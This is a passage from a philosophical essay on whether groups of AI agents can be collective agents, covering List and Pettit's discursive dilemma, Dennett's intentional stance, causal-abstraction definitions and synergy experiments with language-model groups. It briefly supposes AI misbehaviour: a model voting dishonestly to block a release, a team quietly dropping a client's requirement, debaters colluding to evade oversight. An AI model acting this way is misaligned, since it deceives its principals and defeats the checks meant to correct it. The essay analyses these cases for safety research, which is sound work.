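**Limiting disagreement.** *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that a group can avoid the problem if its members' judgments are unidimensionally aligned. This means that we can line up the members so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose judgments are consistent. The three reviewers can't be lined up this way. Their views on *p* and *q* require A to stand between B and C, but only A thinks the update is ready, so A would have opponents on both sides on that question. Copies of one model may often agree closely enough for majority voting to work, but a team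 can't count on it.

**Having no view on some questions.** If the group accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of its members do, it will never accept *p*, *q* and "not both" together. If it did, fewer than a third of the members would reject each statement, so at least one member would accept all three, which no consistent member does. However, the reviewers would need unanimity to reach this threshold, and they aren't unanimous about anything, so they could not decide whether the update is secure.

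**The team could let one member decide.** If model A's judgments always become the team's, the team will be as consistent as A. But Pettit points out that we might then describe the whole arrangement as a single agent, the dictator, whose wishes the others carry out.

**Treating propositions differently.** Procedures that give up systematicity are the most important for List and Pettit's account. In a *premise-based procedure*, the group votes only on *p* and *q* and derives its answer on "*p* and *q*". The reviewers would accept both premises and release the update, although two of the three think it isn't ready. In a *sequential procedure*, the group takes the propositions in some order, and its earlier decisions are binding. If they already settle a proposition, the group accepts what follows and ignores the vote. The order can determine the result:

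| Order of decisions | The team's view | Majority overruled on |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, then *p and q* | Secure, meets the specification, ready | Readiness |
| *p*, *p and q*, then *q* | Secure, does not meet the specification, not ready | The specification |
| *q*, *p and q*, then *p* | Not secure, meets the specification, not ready | Security |

Whoever sets the order can therefore sometimes choose the outcome without casting a vote, which gives a manager agent considerable power.

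Pettit prefers a procedure that lets the members reconsider. They take a provisional vote on each question and adopt the result if it fits their earlier decisions. Otherwise, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which one to give up. Pettit allows for many variants. For example, a committee could check for consistency and call for a new discussion, or it could list the consistent combinations and let all the members choose among them. If nobody will give way, the group fails and may have to dissolve.

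Most of the reviewers accept *p*, most accept *q* and most accept "not both", but the three can't all be true. A team that takes a consistent position on all three must therefore overrule a majority on at least one of them, whichever procedure it uses.

Sometimes a group holds a view that none of its members holds. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three reject the pay sacrifice, but each premise has a majority of two to one. Under a premise-based procedure, in which the majority view on each premise determines the decision, the company makes the sacrifice.

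This is the main reason for treating the attitudes as the group's own. We can't find out what the company has decided by asking its members whether they want the pay sacrifice, because their answers would suggest the opposite decision. We need to know which premises the company has accepted and what it thinks follows from them. Pettit adds that when a group resolves its inconsistencies by discussion, its members can choose among several consistent positions, so their votes alone don't determine the outcome. He concludes that such a group has to make up its mind as it goes along.

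### The argument for realism

A group with procedures like these behaves somewhat as if it had a mind. List offers an argument for going further and saying that organised groups really are agents:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it really has the property.
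3. Therefore, we have a provisional justification for thinking that these collectives really are intentional agents.

List supports premise 1 with examples from the social sciences. One comes from the economic theory of the firm, where List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. Another comes from international relations, where scholars often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a strategic game. In List's view, bitter disagreement among members about what such a group should do doesn't count against its agency, as long as we still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

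Premise 2 rests on the general view that we should decide what exists by asking what is indispensable to our best scientific theories. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena, so we have good reason to think both are real. This justification is provisional because scientists may revise a theory, or we may have special reasons to distrust it.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 1, especially the word "cannot". List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute, so two groups can differ in their attitudes only if their members differ in some way. The claim is that observers who look only at the members will miss something they need. This is weaker than saying that a complete description of the members would leave something out, and most objections to realism rely on the difference between the two claims.

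### Is group agency only a useful fiction?

Critics of realism deny that groups are agents in their own right. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three versions of this view and rejects them all. The first holds that ascribing agency to a group is a metaphor, the second that the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and the third that group agents have no indispensable role in explaining the social world.

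Velasquez objects that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, which comes closest to the charge that group agency is a metaphor. He could accept that the team's as-if belief differs from its members' beliefs and still deny that it is a real belief, because no conscious mind holds it. This is a better objection than claiming that "the team believes the update is ready" is shorthand for what its members believe, which is false in the reviewers' case because most of them believe the update is not ready.

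List and Pettit cannot use the discursive dilemma to answer this version of the objection, because the dilemma shows nothing about consciousness. They have to rely on their definition of agency, which does not require consciousness. According to Fourie, List holds that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all realise agency. As before, the objection would also imply that a single unconscious language model cannot have goals.

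Kirk Ludwig's reductive individualism is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on consciousness. On Ludwig's analysis, "we built the house" is true when there was a single event of building the house to which each of us, and nobody else, contributed. The sentence requires several agents and one event, but no additional agent called "we". Ludwig explains the actions of companies partly through what he calls proxy agency. When a lawyer signs a contract for a company, other people have given the lawyer a role in which that signature counts as the company's.

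An individualist could explain the reviewers' decision in the same way. Two models voted that the update was secure, two voted that it met the specification, and under a rule the models follow, these votes led to the update's release. This explanation includes a rule, but its only agents are individual models. It also explains how the update could be released when most of the reviewers opposed releasing it. The discursive dilemma refutes the claim that a group's view on each question is just the majority's view on it, but Ludwig's view doesn't depend on that claim.

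Pettit could reply that members who act for a group have to keep track of what the group is committed to. A reviewer who joins next week will treat the update as ready because the team has decided that it is, and may never learn who voted for what. The team will still act on that decision after all three original models are gone. The individual votes would still explain how the decision arose, but an observer could better predict the team's next step from the decision itself.

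How much better depends on how the members behave. Suppose that model B cares only about stopping the release and knows that the team uses a premise-based procedure. B believes the update is secure, but it can vote that it isn't. The team then rejects *p* and holds the update back, as B wanted. To predict this, an observer would need to know what B wants and what it expects the other models to do. If members regularly vote strategically, we will often learn less from the group's official beliefs than from looking at the members. Developers can reduce the problem by training models to report their judgments honestly, but they can't assume that this eliminates it.

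*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) is a more direct attack on premise 1. Spiegel prefers the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account, in which people evolved the ability to align their intentions, first as partners in a hunt and later as members of large cultures with common norms. On this account, group behaviour is what individuals do when they synchronise, so there is no need to add a group agent. Spiegel accepts that talking about groups as agents can be simpler, but thinks it is simpler only for practical purposes. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a statistical description of every particle in a gas, yet physicists can derive them from statistical mechanics. With enough research, perhaps with AI's help, scientists might likewise explain what any group does in terms of its members.

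This comparison supports a reduction of group agency better than it supports Spiegel's denial that group agents exist. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of particles, but they don't conclude that gases have no temperature. If group agency were like temperature, groups would be agents, and we would know what their agency consists of. Spiegel's point does weaken the claim that group agency is "indispensable", though. The point matters more for AI teams than for companies, because developers can often log every message the agents exchange and run the same team many times. Explaining a group's behaviour in terms of its individual members might be feasible for nine coding agents even where it is impractical for a large company.

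Spiegel also thinks List and Pettit draw the wrong lesson from their theorem. When a group can't combine its members' judgments consistently, we could say that it has failed to form a joint view, or that its members have simply gone along with some output. We could also relax the conditions until a consistent result is possible. Spiegel sees no reason to introduce a group mind. The criticism is partly unfair, because a premise-based procedure does relax the conditions, and List and Pettit's claim is about groups that have relaxed them. But Spiegel is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish that any group agent exists. A program could apply a premise-based rule to the votes of strangers and print consistent judgments, but there would be no agent if nobody acted on them. The theorem supports realism only together with evidence that the group acts on its judgments.

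Townsend raises a different problem about how a group agent could come into existence. Pettit says that a collection of people becomes a group agent by adopting procedures that keep its views consistent. But adopting a procedure seems to be an action of the group, which would apparently have to be an agent already. Townsend accepts that individuals who share a purpose can each see the need for consistency, but doubts that Pettit can explain how they respond to it collectively. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status depends partly on recognition by others. An AI team can avoid the problem because a developer can install its procedures from outside. In an AI ecosystem, the members would have to establish the procedures themselves, or the procedures would have to develop gradually without anyone intending them.

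### Telling group agents from pretenders

Pettit's chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes two kinds of evidence for agency. One is how a system deals with its impersonal environment, as the robot does with the bottles, and the other is how it deals with other agents. The chapter argues that in practice only the second kind can establish that a group is an agent. A likely reason is that a group always acts on the physical world through its members, so an observer can usually explain the effects member by member. All the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as people can.

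Pettit explains commitment by the excuses it rules out. If I merely report that I intend to help you and then don't, I can say that I was mistaken about my intention or that I changed my mind. A group can't say that it was mistaken, because it comes to have the intention when its official voice declares it. It can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind, if it values being trusted enough to keep its word. A company does this when it signs a contract, and the law holds it to the contract even after the directors who approved it have left.

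One could test an AI team by letting it promise to deliver by Friday, replacing several of its agents, and giving the new ones a good reason to break the promise. If they keep it because the team made it, or openly renegotiate it, the commitment belongs to something that outlasts the agents who first agreed to it. The promise alone would be weak evidence of this.

Some groups that appear to be agents only express the decisions of one member. If one manager model decides everything and speaks for the team as "we", the team may keep its word perfectly, but only because the manager does. A developer could test for this by changing the manager's opinion while leaving the team's records and the other members unchanged. If the team's position immediately changes to match the manager's, the team has no position of its own.

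An AI team would need at least the following procedures to qualify as a group agent on List and Pettit's account:

- a way to turn the members' judgments into judgments and goals of the team, without simply adopting those of one member
- a lasting record of these, which new members also follow
- a check for conflicts between new decisions and old ones, with the authority to change either
- a way to assign actions on the basis of the record, including to members who disagree with it
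- a voice through which the team can make commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

None of this requires advanced AI. A few language models with a shared file and strict instructions could probably do most of it, at least for a while. Such a team could also be dangerous in a way its members are not. Even if each reviewer applies exactly the standards the client wants, the team can release an update that two of them would have held back.

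List and Pettit exclude markets and crowds because these have no such procedures. A crowd never forms a joint judgment that its members then have to act on. A market is a harder case because it removes some inconsistencies. If a token is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders can buy it on the first and sell it on the second until the prices meet. But each trader does this for a profit, and no market-wide goal guides what they do next. When most traders want incompatible things, the market, like Townsend's television viewers, has no decision to make.

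### The three test cases

The **software team** is organised, but because a project manager is in charge, it resembles a group with Hobbes's single spokesperson. Unless the shared workspace contains rules that also bind the manager, it is simplest to treat the manager as an agent with eight helpers. The sepsis task, in which no program can meet both the detection target and the cost limit, shows that the team lacks a way to keep its commitments consistent. Each coder could work sensibly on one requirement, like a reviewer who judges one premise, while the team as a whole would be committed to a contradiction.

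The team would come much closer to being a group agent if it had a procedure for detecting and settling the conflict, but it would not necessarily become safer. It could tell the client that the requirements conflict, or it could drop the detection target without telling the client and consistently pursue the cost limit. In the second case, the team would have a goal that its principal doesn't share, even if most of the coders would have preferred to keep the target.

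The trading market does not qualify as a group agent. Its agents had no way to form a joint judgment and no record of joint decisions, and nobody could have made a contract with them as a group. Between them, the agents kept buying and selling at the same time. This would seem irrational in a single investor, but the market had no joint plan that it could frustrate. The company that operated the market may well be a group agent, but that would not make the market one.

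The **million copies** don't qualify either, because they never combine their judgments. They would probably agree with each other more often than the members of any company do, which would make it easier to combine their judgments consistently. Suppose a developer asked a thousand of them the same connected questions and acted on the majority's answers. Because a model can answer differently on different runs, the discursive dilemma could arise even among identical copies, and the developer would then need a procedure for resolving it. But as long as the developer alone acted on the results, the copies would be a panel of advisers.

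The agents on the message board come closer to being a group agent than the market or the copies do. Their rules about shared files persisted when an agent stopped responding, but these rules mostly settled who could do what. There is no sign that the board had a procedure for deciding as a whole what to believe or aim for, and each agent decided for itself whether to join the attack. Anyone could post under any name, so an outsider could not have held the board to a promise. Some of the small teams with coordinators may have met more of the conditions, but an investigator would first have to rule out that each was just one agent giving orders to the others.

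## Collective agency as successful prediction

List and Pettit's account requires us to look inside a group for procedures that give it judgments and goals. Other researchers look only at the group's behaviour, and count the group as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict that behaviour well. A loosely organised population can pass this test more easily than List and Pettit's. Jørgensen and colleagues' examples of possible collective agents include improvising jazz musicians and a school of fish avoiding a predator, which have no leader. They even include the buyers and sellers in a market, who don't want the same things.

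### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we would calculate what every component does under the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, we would work through the program and assume that the machine runs it correctly, but the best chess programs were already too complex for this in 1971. An opponent does better to take the *intentional stance* and ask which move would be best for a player that knows the position and wants to win.

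*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turns it into a general procedure. We treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that this works for chess computers, whether or not they really have beliefs. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and abundantly predict this way is a believer in the fullest sense. List notes that philosophers often apply the same test to organised collectives.

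The intentional stance lets us predict things about people, animals and chess computers that we could not have predicted otherwise. Dennett uses a lectern to answer the objection that this test is far too easy to pass. He imagines that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. But we already knew the lectern would keep still, and we invented the belief and desire to fit. Predictions from the intentional stance needn't be exact. We may be confident that a trader won't buy shares in utilities today, even though nobody can work out precisely which shares the trader will buy.

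Dennett also has a reply to critics such as Spiegel, who expect that scientists could eventually explain any group in terms of its members. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while dialling to order 500 shares of General Motors. But if they don't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, a developer with a complete log of an AI team's messages might still not know which messages could have been different without changing the result.

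### Agents in a causal model

Dennett gives no exact standard for a good prediction and no method for comparing a model of a group with a model of its members. Jørgensen and colleagues supply both in mathematical form. They start with a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose a courier chooses a route every morning. The route is a decision, the traffic is a chance event, and the courier's utility is higher when the parcel arrives earlier.

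In a *mechanized* causal game, each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that produces its values. The mechanism behind the traffic is the probability of a jam on each road, and the mechanism behind the decision is the courier's policy, such as "always take the motorway". We can then study how one mechanism responds to changes in the others, for example whether the courier switches to a policy of taking the ring road when the city closes a motorway lane.

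The definition of an agent has four parts:

1. A *utility function* *U* gives a number to every combination of values that the variables can take.
2. A *context* *c* is a setting of all the mechanisms except the one we are studying. A *rationality relation* *R* specifies, for every context, the set *R*(*c*) of policies that would be rational for something with utility *U*. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use *best response*, on which *R*(*c*) contains the policies with the highest expected utility in *c*.
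3. Let *F*(*c*) be the policy that the thing actually adopts in context *c*. It is an (*R*, *U*)-agent if *F*(*c*) is in *R*(*c*) for every *c*.
4. It is a *non-trivial* agent if, in addition, there are two contexts in which it responds differently to the same inputs.

This test is demanding because it must be met "for every *c*". A courier who always takes the motorway may look perfectly rational while it is open, but not once it closes.

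To decide whether several agents can count as one, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, in which a simple high-level causal model gives the same answers about interventions as a detailed low-level one. Call the low-level variables *L* and the high-level variables *H*. A function τ translates values of *L* into values of *H*, and a function ω translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The simple model is a *mechanized abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate:

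*P*(τ(*L*) after *i*) = *P*(*H* after ω(*i*))

In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same probabilities as simplifying first and then intervening. If a model has several equilibria, the equation must hold for the whole set of them. The abstraction is *strong* if every high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction replaces its members with a single decision-maker that meets the definition of an agent.

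### Why the actor-critic pair counts as one agent

The actor-critic algorithm, in which one component predicts rewards and the other chooses actions, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the actor chooses once between action 0 and action 1. The action affects whether the world ends up in state 0 or 1, and the state affects whether a reward arrives. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1.

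The critic loses utility in proportion to the square of its prediction error, so its best policy is to predict the expected reward of each action:

*Q*(0) = (1 − *s*₀)*r*₀ + *s*₀*r*₁

*Q*(1) = (1 − *s*₁)*r*₀ + *s*₁*r*₁

The actor's utility is the critic's prediction *Q* for the chosen action, so the actor chooses the action with the higher *Q*. If *s*₀ = 0.2, *s*₁ = 0.8, *r*₀ = 0.1 and *r*₁ = 0.9, then *Q*(0) = 0.26 and *Q*(1) = 0.74, and the actor chooses action 1. Swapping the rewards of the two states also swaps the predictions, so the actor then chooses action 0.

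The high-level model has one agent and no critic. The agent calculates expected rewards with the same two formulas and chooses the action with the highest one. It therefore makes the same choice as the pair for all values of *s* and *r*, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the model is a strong mechanized abstraction.

This solves a puzzle about incentives. The actor and critic together reliably steer the world into whichever state brings more reward, even though a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither has any reason to influence the state of the world. A safety auditor who examined each component's incentives separately would miss the pair's tendency to steer.

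The single-agent model is also limited because it covers changes to the states, the rewards and the actor, but not to the critic. If a saboteur reversed the critic's predictions, the actor would choose the worse action and the single-agent model would be wrong. The pair maximises the reward its designer chose, so the example shows how a collective goal can arise but not how it could become misaligned.

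### When a group cannot be an agent

For safety, we would also like to prove that some groups are not agents. Proposition 16 in Jørgensen and colleagues is a first result of this kind. It makes three assumptions:

- The high-level model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the low-level one.
- The translation τ never merges different inputs to the group into one. In mathematical terms, it is injective on those inputs.
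- Each member of the group has an *independent mechanism*, which means that it keeps the same policy whatever the other mechanisms are.

It follows that the group is not a non-trivial agent in the high-level model, since a non-trivial agent would respond differently in at least two contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, we can produce any two high-level contexts by intervening at the low level. The members keep their policies in both, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Because τ doesn't merge any inputs, the same holds for the group in the high-level model.

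The assumption about merging inputs is necessary. A shop might always close for snow and never for rain, while a high-level model records only "bad weather". If snow becomes more common, the shop will close more often in bad weather. It will seem to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same.

A system also has to do more than react to its input to violate the assumption about independent mechanisms. A thermostat that switches on the heating whenever the room is cold reacts to its input, but its policy stays the same, as does that of a language model with fixed weights. Strictly speaking, neither is a non-trivial agent unless we count the designer or the training process, which would have produced a different policy in different circumstances. We therefore can't use the proposition to show that a population of fixed models is safer than its members, because by this standard a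 single fixed model isn't a non-trivial agent either.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help verify AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and so became one agent with a different goal. However, debaters trained against each other adapt their policies in response, so Proposition 16 would not apply to the training process. Jørgensen and colleagues regard the proposition as a first example and call for a more complete theory.

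Even members that respond to each other and want exactly the same thing may fail to form a collective agent. Suppose that two AI agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, choosing 0 is the best response, so they can get stuck with a utility of 1. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. The two-agent model has two equilibria but the one-agent model has only one, so the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether AI systems with a common goal act as one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

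### Does any behaviour fit some goal?

Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes acts rationally whatever they do. Anything can therefore be modelled as a best-response agent by giving it a constant utility function. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field of inferring goals from behaviour, have known this since around 2000. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) includes the examples of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which we could describe as wanting the room at 20°C, and a rock, which we could describe as wanting to roll down a hill. If every collection of AI systems has some goal in this sense, we learn nothing from saying that an ecosystem has one.

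The definition of a non-trivial agent doesn't remove the problem, because it excludes only things that never change their policy. Anything whose policy changes, even erratically, still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues have a better answer, which is that a constant utility function yields no false predictions only because it yields no substantive ones. Dennett makes essentially the same point about the lectern.

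So the claim that a group has a goal must be falsifiable. We should decide in advance what kinds of utility function to allow, estimate the group's utility function from the results of some interventions, and use it to predict the results of others. The predictions should be more accurate than those of a model without goals. Otherwise, the goal might add nothing to our predictions, as with the lectern.

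### Five countries and three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues simulate a version of this with five countries and 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the world total. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

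The high-level model has five agents, one for each country. Each country has the utility *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², and its best response is *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*. The researchers first estimated *D*/*B* for each country, usually from how it reacted when only foreigners' preferences changed. Then they trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's *A*/*B*. They tested the model on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the outcome that would occur with no intervention.

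| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Maximises the sum of citizens' utilities, with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | Adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | Follows one randomly chosen citizen | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

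The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves result was certain to be good because adding utility functions of this form gives another function of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly an agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from fitting the model.

Median voting has no such guarantee, which makes its result more interesting, but the test is still easier to pass than it looks. For any five pollution levels, we can set each country's *A*/*B* to 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*), and those levels become the equilibrium. Treating the countries as agents therefore rules out no outcome, as long as the network can output any five values of *A*/*B*. A network could do well even if the countries had no stable goals, provided that pollution depended on citizens' preferences in a regular way. Comparing the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without any goals, would have been more informative.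 A harder test would be to estimate a country's goal from changes at home and then predict how it reacts to changes abroad.

The random dictator result is also harder to interpret than it looks in the table. In any single draw, the country acts on the dictator's utility function, so it is as rational as a country can be. But no model can predict the outcome accurately without information about who the dictator is. The failure shows that no single goal predicts a country whose ruler changes at random, even though the researchers made prediction easier by using an average of citizens' values for *D*/*B*.

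Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it involved no AI agents. Their models describe equilibria, in which each agent's policy is already suited to the others' policies. Learning agents may instead keep adapting to one another in cycles. An AI ecosystem to which companies keep adding new models might never settle long enough for such a model to apply.

### Information that no member carries

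*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests groups of real language models, but for a different property called *synergy*, which is information that several parts carry only together. If we toss two coins, for example, we have to see both to learn anything about whether they match. Two copies of the same newspaper, by contrast, carry *redundant* information, because each contains everything in the other.

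In Riedl's experiment, ten agents play a guessing game. Each picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and aren't told how many others are playing. After each round, the only feedback they receive is whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten use the same strategy, their total moves in steps of ten and tends to jump back and forth over the target, so they need to behave differently.

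Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt adds a character for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the personas and also tells agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

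One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members. Let *V* be the group's error in a round, *V*′ its error in the next round, and *X*ₖ the guess of agent *k*, measured from an equal share of the target. *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. The measure is

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*′)

If *S* is positive, the group's current error contains more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when their information is measured separately and summed. The sum counts shared information repeatedly, so redundancy lowers *S* and can make it negative even when there is synergy. Riedl therefore also measured the synergy between pairs of agents, and how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error.

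| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median *S* above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

The theory-of-mind prompt made groups more predictable from their members' guesses, but pairwise synergy was least common with that prompt. Three agents together also provided hardly any information about the next error beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl thinks the agents mainly aligned with the shared feedback. Agents with personas developed more distinct and stable habits, such as guessing consistently high or low, and the theory-of-mind prompt strengthened this effect.

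There is evidence of synergy, but it depends on the analysis. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significantly positive *S*, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the case for synergy rests on tests that pool all the groups. Riedl also repeated the pairwise analysis with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two. Only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy after a correction for simulated agents that follow the midpoint strategy, while only the other two conditions showed it after a simpler correction for trends over time.

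Groups with more synergy did not necessarily play better, either. GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. Groups of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also showed pairwise synergy in the pooled test but found the target in at most 14% of games.

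Synergy is therefore weak evidence of agency, because even the two coins have it, and they have no goals. Riedl likewise warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy. The experiment also couldn't reveal a goal that the group had developed for itself, because the prompt told every agent what the group should achieve. A further test would be to change the hidden target mid-game and check whether the group adjusts as a single player would.

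Synergy also depends on the researcher's choices. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They add that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what period. Researchers have to justify these choices and check whether other choices give the same result.

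### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues think that we can't avoid such choices when we judge whether anything is an agent. They divide agency into four conditions and argue that each depends on a decision by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. But when someone uses a stick to feel their way, we can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies something as a source depends on which variables we put into the model.
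- An agent has goals. Since some goal fits any behaviour, we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes in the rule.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such decisions a *reference frame* and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Others have reached similar conclusions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and suggest studying how it emerges in simulations of many agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematics of treating systems "as if" they were agents and leaves open whether there are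 further conditions for being a "true" agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that we can usually interpret the same system as an agent in many ways.

This matters more for groups than for individuals. We rarely argue about what counts as part of a person, but an AI ecosystem might or might not include its users, the companies that run it and the websites its members visit. Someone determined to find an agent could keep redrawing the boundary until they found a pattern by chance.

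Dennett has a good reply to the claim that agency is therefore merely subjective. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Two observers might disagree about whether an ecosystem is an agent and still agree about what would happen if its largest member shut down. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may predict equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. Abel and colleagues also mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame. If we choose one this way, we need to test it on new data, because the best of many frames will often fit the original data by luck.

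A more serious difficulty for AI safety is that the argument for catastrophe is about what a system would do with much more power than it has now. Jørgensen and colleagues can prove that their one-agent model of the actor-critic pair holds for all rewards and states because they know every rule in the system. With language models, we can only test a sample of situations. A model that treats an ecosystem as an agent might predict the ecosystem's ordinary behaviour very well and still fail once the ecosystem's members control far more money or infrastructure.

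### Predicting the team, the market and the copies

The **software team** is the easiest of the three to test. In the sepsis task, the detection target and the cost limit conflict. If the client raised the limit from $1,000 to $1,500 per patient, the conflict would disappear. A single agent that cared about both requirements would then try to meet both, but a team whose coders had each settled on their own part of an earlier compromise might not.

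We could repeat this with many cost limits and detection targets. If one stable trade-off between missed cases and money predicted the results, we would have good reason to treat the team as an agent that acts on that trade-off. If the team kept giving up detection to save money, against the client's wishes, this would be evidence that its goals were misaligned, even if we knew nothing about how it made decisions. We should also try a model in which the project manager is the only agent and the coders are its tools. If that model predicts the results equally well, the experiment gives us no reason to ascribe the goal to the team.

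It is hard to find a goal that makes useful predictions about the trading market. An agent that wanted to increase the accounts' combined wealth would probably have traded much less, since every trade cost a fee and few accounts finished in profit. Saying that the market wanted to generate fees would treat it like the lectern, with a goal chosen to fit what we already knew. To take that goal seriously, we would need it to predict something new, such as the agents changing how they traded to keep revenue high if the operator changed the fee. Nothing in the published results suggests this. The growing similarity between portfolios doesn't require a common goal either, because similar models that see the same prices would tend to make similar choices.

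Still, the market's lack of joint procedures doesn't settle the matter here, though it disqualifies the market on List and Pettit's account. Proposition 16 can't settle it either. The proposition requires each trading agent to keep a fixed policy, which might have happened if the users had left their settings alone. But any manageable model of the market would describe it by a few prices and totals, and so would merge many situations that the agents could tell apart.

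If we know that each of the **million copies** tries to help its own user, we can easily predict them one by one, and we learn nothing more by treating them as a single agent. To look for a collective goal, we could switch off half the copies. A collective agent that wanted to help as many users as possible would try to take over the abandoned work, while separate copies would keep helping only their own users. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly cloned or synchronised parts provide only redundant information, so the copies' similarity doesn't produce synergy either.

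The answer may change if we include the model's training. All the copies follow the same policy, and a developer who retrains the model changes them all at once. The effects of retraining are easier to predict if we treat the copies as one policy acting in a million places rather than as a million matching policies. The copies could then count as one agent, but that agent would be the model they share, not a group they had formed.

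## Unity of purpose and conflict among the parts

A single-agent model can predict a group well in one situation and badly in another, because its members want different things. Some philosophers conclude that nothing counts as an agent unless its parts work towards one overall goal. If so, an AI ecosystem could hardly be an agent, since its members serve different owners. Others point out that people have conflicting wishes and are still agents.

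### Unity of purpose

Biologists often explain evolved behaviour as if animals were rational agents. They say, for example, that swallows fly south because they "want" to escape the cold. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, defends this habit, but only for organisms with *unity of purpose*, meaning that their traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. That goal is the organism's fitness (roughly, its success at surviving and reproducing). A person has unity of purpose if their goals support each other, or at least don't clearly conflict, and their actions tend to further those goals. Everyone falls short of this sometimes, but if someone falls far enough short, we can no longer say what they believe or want.

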